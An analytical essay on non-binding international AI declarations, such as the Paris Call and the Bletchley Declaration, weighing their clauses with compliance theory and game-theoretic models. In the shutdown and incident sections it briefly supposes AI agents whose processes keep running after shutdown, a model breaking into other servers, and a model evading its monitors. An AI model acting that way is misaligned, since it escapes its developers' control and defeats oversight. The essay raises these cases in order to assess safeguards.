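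Domestic politics matters too, though scholars disagree about how much. Guzman and Meyer point out that most governments face no serious legislative check on making treaties, so the American wish to avoid Congress may not be typical. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, adds that when governments disagree about how formal an organisation should be, power helps decide who prevails. The form of an AI declaration might therefore reflect the domestic difficulties of its most powerful participant.

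A non-binding agreement can also weaken a binding one. Shaffer and Pollack, in *Hard v. Soft Law*, show that the two often work against each other. For instance, governments that dislike a treaty's testing requirements could promote a looser declaration on the same subject and cite it as the international consensus.

### What a good compliance record shows

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that governments tend to keep their agreements. They call this an assumption because nobody can measure compliance in general. For example, it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They find the assumption plausible because following an agreed rule saves officials the effort of reconsidering it, because negotiators shape agreements to suit their governments' interests, and because governments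 feel obliged to obey treaties. Governments probably feel less obliged to follow a declaration that disclaims any legal duty, but the other two reasons still apply.

Chayes and Chayes think governments seldom break treaties deliberately. They cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who searched two hundred years of US foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases where an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of compliance. In their view, noncompliance more often occurs because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the capacity to comply, or the necessary changes take time.

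Capacity is a particular problem when a treaty aims to change what private actors do. Governments that promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions have to change the behaviour of power companies and drivers, which takes laws, regulators and money. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help. Wealthy governments can struggle too. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme obtained supplies from the United States and West Germany despite their export controls. A government that promises to have frontier models tested faces a similar problem and may first have to set up a testing institute.

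If these are the main causes of breaches, the remedies are clearer wording, technical assistance, better ways to settle disputes and more transparency. Critics call proponents of this view the "managerial" school. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply but think this proves little. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts to learn whether budget cuts have harmed the orchestras. The orchestras have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals and still make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

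Governments also rarely spend years negotiating agreements they expect to break, so the agreements available for study are mostly ones they found easy to keep. This selection problem might explain why Keohane found so few inconvenient commitments. Downs and colleagues therefore ask about an agreement's *depth*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

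In one model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating. The countries will keep to a 5 percent cut if each would respond to cheating with two periods of high tariffs. Even the threat of permanently returning to high tariffs can support a cut of only about 37 percent.

Several well-known treaties fit this account. SALT II, the second US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. When trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, governments also made violations much easier to punish. Some breaches were plainly deliberate. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded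 its announced size by 20 percent. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about or suspected.

The two schools also disagree about a design requirement for oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. The managerial school regards this as a success for its approach. Downs and colleagues emphasise that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, and that detention cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The explanations are compatible, since inspectors can check for a tank much more easily than they can trace an oil slick, and the threat of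 detention gave owners a reason to comply. A government that could keep a non-compliant AI model off its market would have similar leverage, but that leverage would come from national law.

Downs and colleagues concede that their measure of depth relies on a guess about what states would have done without an agreement. They also acknowledge that the arms treaties at the end of the cold war made deep cuts without enforcement provisions, although the Soviet collapse makes those treaties hard to interpret. And they think new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

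Their main argument still holds despite these concessions, and it applies strongly to AI. If a developer would have built a shutdown mechanism anyway, its compliance with a declaration calling for one is not evidence that the declaration had any effect. An agreement can also fail when everyone complies. Members of the international whaling convention kept to their quotas, but whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high. A testing standard that is too easy to pass could fail in the same way.

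### A shared test format

Game theory helps separate promises that need enforcement from those that don't. For example, two government institutes that test AI models might want to compare results, and each can use either of two reporting formats. The table gives institute A's payoff first and institute B's second, in invented units.

| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A uses format 1 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
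| A uses format 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Institute A prefers format 1 and institute B prefers format 2, so they may argue about which to adopt. But once they settle on format 1, switching alone would reduce A's payoff from 3 to 0 and B's from 2 to 0, so neither needs to threaten the other. Guzman and Meyer's example of such a *coordination game* is a non-binding memorandum under which 27 member states harmonise their ship inspections.

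A treaty would work too, and governments might prefer one if they feared their interests would change. But a memorandum is usually quicker, and lower-ranking officials who know the subject can often conclude it themselves.

This result depends on both institutes wanting comparable test results. A government whose leading developer would score badly might prefer a format that nobody else uses. A shared format also doesn't guarantee honest reporting, because an institute can fill in the agreed form correctly but leave out an embarrassing test, and may gain by doing so.

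### Costly restraint

A promise to delay or limit a powerful model is different, because each government may do best by breaking the promise while the other keeps it. Let R be what each government gets per round when both hold back, T what a government gets by cheating while the other holds back, and P what each gets when neither holds back. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, T is larger than R and R is larger than P. In a single round, both governments would cheat, even though both would be better off if both held back.

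Restraint can last if the game continues and each government stops cooperating for good once it discovers cheating. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one, and let k be the number of rounds a cheater enjoys before the other finds out. A government that always complies receives R in every round, which adds up to

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

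A cheater gets T for k rounds and P in every round after that. Its total is

[T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k] / (1 − d).

Complying is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k. Rearranging gives the condition

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5. Restraint can hold if others take six rounds to discover cheating, since 0.9^6 is about 0.53, but it fails if they take seven, since 0.9^7 is about 0.48. Compliance has a total payoff of 30, while cheating has a payoff of about 28.7 if it stays hidden for six rounds and 30.9 if it stays hidden for seven. If a round lasts three months, restraint can hold only if others discover cheating within a year and a half.

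The longest detection delay that restraint can survive depends heavily on the gain from cheating. If cheating yields only 3.5 per round, the limit is 15 rounds. If it yields 9, the limit is two. This is another form of the depth argument of Downs and colleagues, since modest promises can survive poor monitoring but demanding ones need fast detection. Verdier's *The Dilemma of Informal Governance* uses a different model to reach a related result, that informal arrangements can last in mild prisoner's dilemmas when states have outside options.

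The condition shows only that restraint is possible. Even when it holds, both governments will cheat if each expects the other to. The condition also leaves out what happens to the honest side. If that side gets nothing during six rounds of cheating and P in each round afterwards, its total from the start of the cheating is about 5.3, compared with 10 from open competition throughout. A government unsure of its rival's intentions may therefore refuse to sign an agreement that the rival would have kept.

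### What the games predict for each type of clause

| Type of clause | Gain from breaking it | Prediction without enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions or test formats | None, if participants want comparable results | Likely to hold once they have chosen one |
| Regular meetings and exchange of open research | Small | Likely to hold, with some delays |
| Exchange of sensitive test results | Learning from others while giving nothing | Likely to hold among a few partners who would notice and stop sharing |
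| A safety feature that developers want anyway | Small | High compliance, but little effect |
| Expensive tests before release | Time and money | Likely to hold only if others can soon tell whether the tests took place |
| A pause or limit on training | A lead over rivals | Fragile, and likely to fail if detection is slow |

Vague wording worsens the cases in the later rows of the table. If nobody can say what counts as a breach, governments can't respond to one even when they know all the facts, which is like letting k grow without limit. Chayes and Chayes describe ambiguity as an innocent cause of breaches, but it also helps a government that wants to cheat. Lack of capacity is different because punishment can't make a government do what it is unable to do.

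### How well the model fits AI

The calculation assumed two identical players, but one government may be ahead and expect to do fairly well in an open race. If its P is 2 instead of 1, it will keep the agreement only when others can discover cheating within three rounds. The other government's limit is still six, so both will comply only if cheating can be discovered within three. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models an agreement to pause AI development, gives the leader and the follower separate payoffs. In that model, each country's gain from cooperation limits what it will pay for verification. In our example, the follower gains 2 units per round from mutual restraint and the leader only 1, so the leader would be less willing to pay for inspections.

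Punishment is less credible when there are more parties. Guzman and Meyer doubt that every party to a large environmental agreement would abandon it because one small country had cheated, and each may hope that another will take on the burden of retaliating. The model also leaves out the developers. A company could cheat without its government's knowledge, and the threat against the government would then deter nobody unless the government also controls the company.

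The payoffs may also change. A technical breakthrough could raise T from 5 to 9 after governments have signed, cutting the tolerable delay from six rounds to two. A verification system that was fast enough at signing would then be too slow, even if it worked as planned.

In the model, promises also hold only if the contest is likely to continue for a long time. If there is a 5 percent chance each round that it will end, perhaps because one side wins or the government changes, the effective d falls from 0.9 to 0.855 and the limit falls to four rounds. If both sides know which round is last, they cheat in it because there is no later round in which to punish them. That removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both sides cheat from the start.

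A decisive lead is the most serious problem for the model. The threat works because a cheater eventually falls back to P, but a government that used its hidden rounds to get far ahead might do well even after discovery. If it would then receive 3 per round, as much as under mutual restraint, the right-hand side of the condition rises to 1. Since d^k is always below 1 when cheating goes unnoticed for even one round, the condition cannot be met and restraint fails. *Agreements Have a Clock* similarly treats a late breakout as final, with no chance to punish it.

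Whether such a lead is achievable is disputed and depends partly on how much time a cheater has. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers an agreement between two major states or blocs, near-real-time verification would force a cheater to complete its decisive move very quickly, perhaps within hours. Verification could also make a large lead harder to build, which would reduce the expected value of cheating. But a government that can secretly disable the checks regains the time it needs to cheat.

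## What the AI declarations ask for, clause by clause

Theory predicts which unenforced promises governments tend to keep. Applying it to AI requires knowing what the declarations contain. Press coverage is a poor guide to that, so it is better to read the operative clauses, the sentences in which signatories promise or request something.

Most of what the declarations ask for appears in five texts. In the *Bletchley Declaration* of November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, set out a first common position on frontier AI. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* the same year. Presidents Biden and Xi made a short statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President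 of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal to companies and governments. The Paris Call followed in November and goes into the most detail about developers.

In the table, "partly" means that an outsider could see whether something had happened but not whether it was good enough.

| Clause | Who is addressed | Verb | Main qualifiers | Can outsiders measure compliance? | Deadline | Who checks |
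|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Paris Call:** common evaluation framework | Policy makers, researchers, developers | "committed to establishing" | "building on existing frameworks" | Partly | None | Nobody named |
| Publishing test findings | All signatories | "agree to publish" | Non-sensitive findings only | Partly | None | Nobody named |
| Shared repository | All signatories | "creating" | Contents left open | Yes | None | Nobody named |
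| Safety standards | All signatories | "commit to ensure" | Standards that national authorities set or recognise | Only where standards exist | None | National authorities and outside evaluators |
| Disclosure | Frontier developers | "commit to disclose" | Known risks | Partly | None | Nobody named |
| Outside evaluation | Frontier developers | "support" | "where appropriate and proportionate" | Hardly | None | Nobody named |
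| Shutdown | Frontier developers | "commit to implement" | "within their control" | Only with access and an agreed test | None | Nobody named |
| Internal governance | Frontier developers | "committed to working on" | None | Hardly | None | Unspecified "independent oversight" |
| Incident alerts | All signatories | "recognize the value of" | "exploring whether" a mechanism would help | Hardly | None | Nobody named |
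| Whistleblower channels | Policy makers | "commit to offer" | Systemic risks, reasonable grounds | Yes | None | Nobody named |
| **Bletchley:** safety testing | Frontier developers, who did not sign | "have a particularly strong responsibility" | "appropriate" measures | Hardly | None | Nobody named |
| Next meeting | Governments | "look forward to" | None | Yes | 2024 | Anyone can |
| **Military declaration:** testing | Endorsing states | "should ensure" | "appropriate and rigorous" | Hardly | None | Each state |
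| Deactivation | Endorsing states | "should implement" | "appropriate", "for example" | Hardly | None | Each state |
| **Call for Control:** testing before release | Companies, which did not sign | "call for" | None | Partly | None | "Qualified evaluators" |
| Standards and incident reports | Governments, regional organisations | "call for" | None | Partly | None | Nobody named |
| International institution | UN member states | "call for" | "explore creating" | Partly | None | Nobody named |
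| **US-China, 2024:** nuclear weapons | Both governments | "affirmed the need" | Only the decision to use them | No | None | Nobody named |

Bletchley's plan for another meeting is the only clause here with a date. A clause's verb is a poor guide to how demanding the clause is, because drafters often use firm verbs for things that do not exist yet or that signatories may define for themselves.

### Who signed the Paris Call

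Published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), last edited on the evening of 9 November, lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The next morning Government.nl published a list that adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, a Tokyo developer, leaving nine companies.

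The Dutch list of 10 November appears to be the latest official one, so the best count as of that date is nine governments and nine companies. News reports from later that day still gave six and ten, probably because the reporters had used the first list. Sakana AI may have withdrawn, or an official may have left it out by mistake. The Canadian page describes the statement as open to new endorsements, so more governments and companies may have joined since.

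*PM call with President Macron of France* (10 Downing Street, 2026) confirms that the British prime minister joined Macron's call on AI that day, but this does not show whether Britain signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part, though his government did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

The wording also differs. In the Dutch and French versions, the signatories agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but the Prime Minister of Canada's version omits "verification". The sentence only describes the day's discussions, so the difference probably has no practical effect. It does show what governments give up when they skip the formalities of a treaty. For a treaty, they would normally settle an authentic text and appoint a depositary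 to keep it and the list of parties, but no clause in the Paris Call gives anyone that job.

### A shutdown mechanism for training and internal use

The most useful words in the shutdown clause are "including during training and internal use". Product rules usually apply only once a company puts something on the market. By then, employees may have been using a frontier model for programming or research for months, and outsiders may not know it exists.

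A developer can easily end a training run by stopping the job on its own machines. Stopping a model in internal use is harder if it works as an agent, carrying out long tasks with access to the company's tools and accounts. It may have started processes on several machines, and some of them could continue after someone stops the model. A serious shutdown mechanism would have to find and stop those processes too.

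The clause may not cover the hardest case, in which a model breaks into another company's servers and keeps running there. The Call for Control said that capable AI systems had recently gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". A copy running on another company's servers would arguably no longer be "within" its developer's control, so the clause doesn't clearly require a stop button for it, even though people would badly want one.

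The clause requires developers to have a shutdown mechanism but not to use it. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, overstates this duty by describing the companies as committed to shutting down their systems when things go awry. A railway could comply with a similar rule by fitting brakes to every train without telling drivers when to use them. To require shutdowns, the drafters would have had to list triggers, such as an intrusion into someone else's network, and specify who decides whether one has occurred. Whether outsiders could check the mechanism is a separate technical problem.

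### Outside evaluation "where appropriate"

Developers also commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but the commitment has four qualifiers: "where appropriate", "proportionate to the risk", "as appropriate" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

Some flexibility is reasonable, because a full outside test of every minor update would waste the time of the few people able to run one. The reference to existing practices weakens the clause more, because a developer that already gives a government institute early access can carry on as before, and one that gives nobody access can argue that this is its existing practice. The clause therefore has almost no depth, as Downs and colleagues use the term.

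The clause also does not define "support." Evaluators who can only type questions into a public chat window will learn much less than those who can examine a version of the model without its safety filters, but a developer could describe either arrangement as support. The clause does not require evaluation before release either, so a developer could invite evaluators in after millions of people had begun to use the model.

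Elsewhere in the Paris Call, all signatories accept "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" without these qualifiers. The two passages are hard to reconcile. Lawyers often prefer a specific provision to a general one, and a developer reluctant to be evaluated would point to the passage written for developers.

Developers also promise to disclose the capabilities, limitations and "known risks" of their models, but a company that tests less will know of fewer risks. The promise would be more useful if every developer had to run a minimum set of tests. The drafters also didn't specify who should receive the information or when, so a developer could keep an internal model undisclosed until its release.

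### A common framework, not yet written

That minimum set of tests could come from the common framework for evaluation and risk management that the Paris signatories promise to establish. The framework is supposed to include technical standards, evaluation tools and methods that keep up with the models. Its priorities are misuse, especially in cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks of growing autonomy, including loss of control. If the signatories finish it, they will have the kind of testing standard that earlier AI declarations lacked.

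They have not said who will write it, who will pay or when it is due. They recognise, but do not assign, a role that existing networks "can play". The one network they name is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government AI institutes. The institutes could reasonably wait for instructions from their governments while the governments wait for a proposal from them.

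The signatories also "agree to publish" the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format. The word "agree" is mildly surprising in a document that the United Kingdom appears to have signed, because British drafters usually avoid it in non-binding texts. Once everyone uses the shared format, signatories should keep using it, but they are less certain to report honestly, because each apparently decides which of its own findings are sensitive. A company might easily judge an embarrassing result to be sensitive.

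Anyone will be able to check whether the promised public repository exists, but its usefulness will depend on what it contains. It "could" include benchmarks, risk assessments, stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), but none of these is required, so an almost empty website would technically comply.

A trade-off lies behind the vague wording. Published protocols would let a small country's institute run the same tests as a large country's. But they would also let a developer train its model to pass those tests, and a detailed test of whether a model helps with biological weapons might be useful to an attacker. A workable repository would probably need a public part and a restricted part, with a rule for deciding what goes in each.

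### Strict compliance with whose standards?

The firmest language in the Paris Call concerns safety standards. All signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance" with demanding standards that the responsible national authorities have set or recognised. The commitment covers a model's whole life, under those authorities' supervision.

This promise adds most when the national authority has recognised a voluntary standard, because the company has then promised to follow rules that the law leaves optional. If a law already makes a standard compulsory, the company has to follow it anyway, and the promise adds only some political pressure. If the authority has neither set nor recognised a standard, the company has nothing to comply with.

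Even then, strict compliance may not achieve much if the standard is loose. Some risk management standards, for example, let each company set its own risk tolerance. If a government recognised one of these, developers could easily keep this promise.

It is also unclear which country's authority has jurisdiction. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American companies, and the United States did not sign. French officials might say that their standards apply to any model offered in France, while a company might answer that only its home government can supervise how it trains a model in California. The Paris Call has no rule for choosing between the two authorities, and a developer with a choice might prefer the more lenient one.

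Still, the clause could become more demanding without new negotiations. If a signatory government recognised a detailed testing standard next year, companies under its authority would already have promised to comply. The clause is therefore mainly a task for governments, which have to do the difficult work of recognising detailed standards before companies can keep or break their promise.

Governments promise less about liability. Policy makers "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but they don't promise to pass any. One stated purpose of such laws is to give AI companies legal certainty.

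Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards. One technique, abliteration, edits a model's weights (its internal numbers) so that it stops refusing harmful requests. A company that publishes its weights can't stop people from doing this to their own copies. Several signatories, including Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, publish weights, which may explain the mild verb. The same sentence also calls for preserving the benefits of open models.

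The passage on internal governance sounds strict but is similarly mild. Developers recognise the importance of governance that "must mandate" continuous risk management, real-time monitoring, internal red-teaming and reporting lines that protect researchers. The "must" is part of what they recognise, so they haven't quite promised to do any of it. They are also "committed to working on" a clear governance structure, which doesn't require them to finish one.

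### Incident alerts and whistleblowers

The commitment on incidents weakens with each sentence. Signatories first commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. They then describe rapid alert systems as "essential". Finally, they recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

A working alert system needs a list of reportable incidents, a reporting deadline and someone to receive the reports. The signatories have settled none of these, though they see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents. Classification is a sensible place to start because, without a shared system, each company decides for itself whether a model that evaded its monitors for an hour caused a serious "AI control incident" or a minor bug, and it has an obvious incentive to call it a minor bug.

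The best clause for governments is on whistleblowers. Policy makers commit to offer secure, confidential channels for employees and others to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. A government can set up such a channel without any developer's cooperation, and a journalist can find out whether it exists. Protecting the people who use it is harder and may require a change in employment law, and the drafters set no date for this either.

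### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks so, according to Stanciuc. Stanciuc also notes that the signatories set no shared risk limits. Such a limit might be a level of hacking ability at which every developer would have to add safeguards or stop. Nichols finds it unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, or how effective they can be without the United States and China.

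On the day of the Paris Call, Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts, and more responsibility for developers. His summary is stronger than the text. Developers agreed to support independent and public evaluation only where appropriate, and signatories may withhold findings they consider sensitive. "Everyone" is also an overstatement, since the roughly fifty participants included Bessent.

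A better defence is that a binding text with penalties was not on offer. It would have taken years and would probably have had fewer signatories, and companies can't join a treaty. OpenAI and Anthropic have now signed a commitment that covers models in training and internal use, and legislators can quote it back to them.

The criticism is still correct, and it doesn't depend on penalties. A non-binding text can include a date, a definition of a frontier model and the name of an institute that will report on progress. Each would have made the text more useful at no legal risk. There is little sign that the governments in Paris got the kind of concessions that Raustiala thought negotiators could ask for in return for giving up legal force.

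### What Bletchley left to developers

Compared with the Paris Call, the *Bletchley Declaration* contains almost no instructions. Governments affirm that developers of frontier AI, none of which signed the declaration, have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through safety testing. They also "encourage" relevant actors to be transparent, as appropriate to the context, about their plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities.

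The governments set themselves an agenda of identifying shared risks and building national policies, and said their approaches might differ according to national circumstances. The agenda also covers evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing, which made later work on joint tests easier to justify. The governments mention problems of control but do not include a shutdown clause.

Unlike the Paris statement, the Bletchley Declaration tries to define frontier AI. Its definition covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of "today's most advanced models". It is unclear how to apply this now. If "today" means November 2023, the definition includes many small, cheap models that nobody would now call frontier. If it means the day someone reads the text, a dangerous model can drop out of the definition simply because a better one has been released.

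The governments planned to meet again in 2024 and did so that May in Seoul, where companies also made separate safety commitments. Theory predicts that governments will keep a promise of this kind. The declaration's main achievement may have been that both the United States and China signed it, because they have rarely signed the same text on AI safety and neither signed the Paris Call.

### When the signatory also owns the system

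The military declaration is unusual because the states that endorse it also run the systems it covers. Contractors may build them, but governments can largely hold those contractors to the declaration's terms, because a defence ministry can write a shutdown function into a purchase contract and refuse delivery if it doesn't work.

The United States issued the first version in February 2023 in The Hague, at the first international summit on responsible military use of AI. Sterling reported for Reuters that Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, invited all states to join in implementing norms on military AI. American officials then revised the text with other governments and reissued it in November 2023. Dozens of states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

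Negotiators weakened the deactivation clause between the February and November versions. The February version set a design requirement, calling on states to design and engineer military AI so that people could disengage or deactivate a deployed system that showed unintended behaviour. In the November version, states should implement "appropriate safeguards" against failures, and deactivation is only an example of how they might respond. Negotiators also removed a paragraph on human control over decisions about nuclear weapons. They may have made these changes to attract more endorsements.

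A technical argument for the softer wording is that switching a system off isn't always the safe choice in war. An armed drone that loses power over a town will fall on it, and a ship that switches off its missile defence during an attack may sink. A better rule might require each system to have a safe state, such as returning to base or holding fire, and require a test that the system reaches it. The phrase "appropriate safeguards" allows such a rule, but it also allows much weaker ones.

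The testing clause is more specific about timing than anything in the Paris Call. States should ensure that military AI undergoes "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" within well-defined uses and across its entire life cycle. If a system continues to learn after deployment, they should monitor it to check that critical safety features have not degraded. This monitoring is useful because an inspector can learn little from a one-off test about a system that has since changed.

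Each state assesses its own compliance. Endorsing states say they will release "appropriate information" about how they implement the measures, but they can easily cite military secrecy as a reason to release little. Other governments might see a published policy on testing but never a test result. They would learn even less about a state that chose not to endorse the declaration.

### The Call for Control

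In the Finnish and Norwegian text, which is less than a page long, the leaders call for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. This request to companies is stronger than the promise companies later made in Paris, because it is for testing before release and is not qualified by "where appropriate".

The difference probably has a lot to do with who signed. In September, political leaders could easily agree on demanding requests because the requests applied to companies rather than to themselves. In November the companies had to sign, and the request for testing before release disappeared.

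The word "mandatory" is also less clear than it looks. The leaders ask companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing. A company could satisfy this with an internal rule that its own staff must test each model, and it could change that rule the following week. The leaders could have promised to introduce bills in their parliaments to make testing a legal duty, but they didn't. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that the Call contains no treaty, obligation or possibility of sanctions, and described it as a promise to want to make rules (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*).

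Morten Goodwin, an AI professor at the University of Agder, similarly objected that a signature from Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, does not control what an American company develops. Goodwin accepted that such appeals may be worthwhile in the long run but thought the AI race was happening now. Støre acknowledged that the United States and China would have to be involved.

The second request is for governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. The leaders could do most of this themselves, but they wrote "call for" rather than "we will".

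In the last request, the leaders ask UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A sufficiently powerful model would therefore trigger a meeting. In the NRK article's fact box, which is based on news agency copy, the institution could instead summon states that cross the limits. That would be a step towards enforcement, which the leaders did not propose. Nobody has set the thresholds yet.

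According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries were at the launch on 21 September, including Commission President Ursula von der Leyen but not French President Emmanuel Macron. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, so one more country had joined. It was apparently not France, which Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* still described as a non-signatory on 23 September. The same article warned against reading a missing signature as opposition.

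The Paris Call, which the Élysée published in November, favorably cites the Call for Control as one of the efforts that helped prepare for it, but does not endorse it. France had therefore probably not joined the Call for Control by 23 September, and no later joining date has been confirmed.

Only five of the nine governments on the Dutch list for the Paris Call were among the launch signatories of the Call for Control (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway). Germany, Singapore, South Africa and 12 other countries signed the Call for Control in September but are not on the Paris list. These 15 governments have asked companies to accept testing, but they have not promised to offer whistleblowers a channel or to help build the common framework.

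### The United States and China

Bilateral understandings between the United States and China are short, but they matter for frontier AI because most of the leading developers are in those two countries. They are also harder to interpret. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House summary. The leaders did not sign a joint document, but China's official summary made the same point, so outsiders can quote it to either government.

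The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the systems that inform that decision, such as early warning and target selection. A president who has six minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation is formally in control but may have little real choice. Neither government was known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles, so keeping the promise probably required no change to their plans. Outsiders can't verify compliance because they would have to inspect some of the most secret computer systems in either country.

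A non-binding statement is also easy to abandon. A later president can drop it without withdrawing from anything, just by not repeating it, and the other side may not find out for years. Gizmodo, for example, doubted whether the American commitment to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons was still in force, because the Biden administration had made it.

After another summit, in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. An incident channel is among the easier commitments to sustain without enforcement, because both governments have a reason to keep it working. If an AI agent in one country attacked a power grid in the other, both would want a quick way to explain that nobody had ordered it. They can also test the channel easily by using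 it once a month.

Even with a channel in place, a government can refuse to answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. A more useful arrangement would specify which AI incidents require a call, how soon, and which official must be available to take it. It would also need safeguards against false reassurance, because a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to claim it was an accident.

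The Shenzhen talks in November 2026 produced several accounts. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that this agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

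These accounts are compatible but describe different promises. China's version covers all AI and is very general. Bessent's covers only military decisions and requires that humans be "involved", which is weaker than control, since someone who approves a list of a thousand targets without reading it is still involved. Taken literally, his version is also too broad, because it would rule out automatic defences that must fire at an incoming missile before anyone can react. Negotiators would normally deal with such problems by defining terms and listing exceptions in a written text.

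### What one side's account can require

A commitment that only one government has described can require very little of the other. For Shenzhen, the evidence of China's promise on military decisions comes from an American minister. International law does recognise some oral promises. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would not make difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that this bound Norway. But Ihlen had written the assurance down himself, so the evidence came from the government that had made the promise.

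Bessent's statement can't bind China, because one state can't create obligations for another by announcing them. It might in theory count as a unilateral promise by the United States, as the French statements on nuclear tests did for France, but that argument is also weak. Bessent was describing an understanding he said both leaders had reached, not making a separate American promise. International lawyers also generally presume that heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their countries, while other ministers can do so only in their own fields, and a treasury secretary's field does not obviously include military decisions.

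The practical limits are more important. If both sides have published the same sentence, each can ask the other to explain conduct that seems to breach it, but if only one has, they will first dispute whether the promise exists. China could let AI select targets without human review and not contradict anything it has published about military decisions, although this would be awkward given its general statement about human control. American officials would also struggle to design a test of compliance, since they would first have to guess what China thought it had accepted.

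Others can still use Bessent's account to put some pressure on his own government. A member of Congress can ask the Pentagon which of its systems keep a human involved and what that person does. Chinese officials can quote Bessent if the United States fields a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement. They would have a stronger case if they had confirmed his account, but then American officials could quote it to them too.

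## What older non-binding technical agreements achieved

AI declarations tend to be vague and lack deadlines, but governments have also used non-binding agreements with precise technical content to regulate banks, fight money laundering, limit missile exports and cut nuclear arsenals. All four arrangements are more than thirty years old, so there is a record of what governments did after announcing them.

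### Bank capital

The Basel Committee is a group of central banks and supervisors that sets minimum standards for banks. Its 28 jurisdictions hold 90 percent of the world's banking assets, according to its *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025). Its decisions "have no legal force" (Basel Committee, 2025), so the standards bind banks only after national regulators write them into their own rules.

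The central standard requires a bank's capital to be at least 8 percent of its *risk-weighted assets*, with extra buffers required on top. Capital is roughly the shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, with the riskier ones counted more heavily. Another standard requires enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

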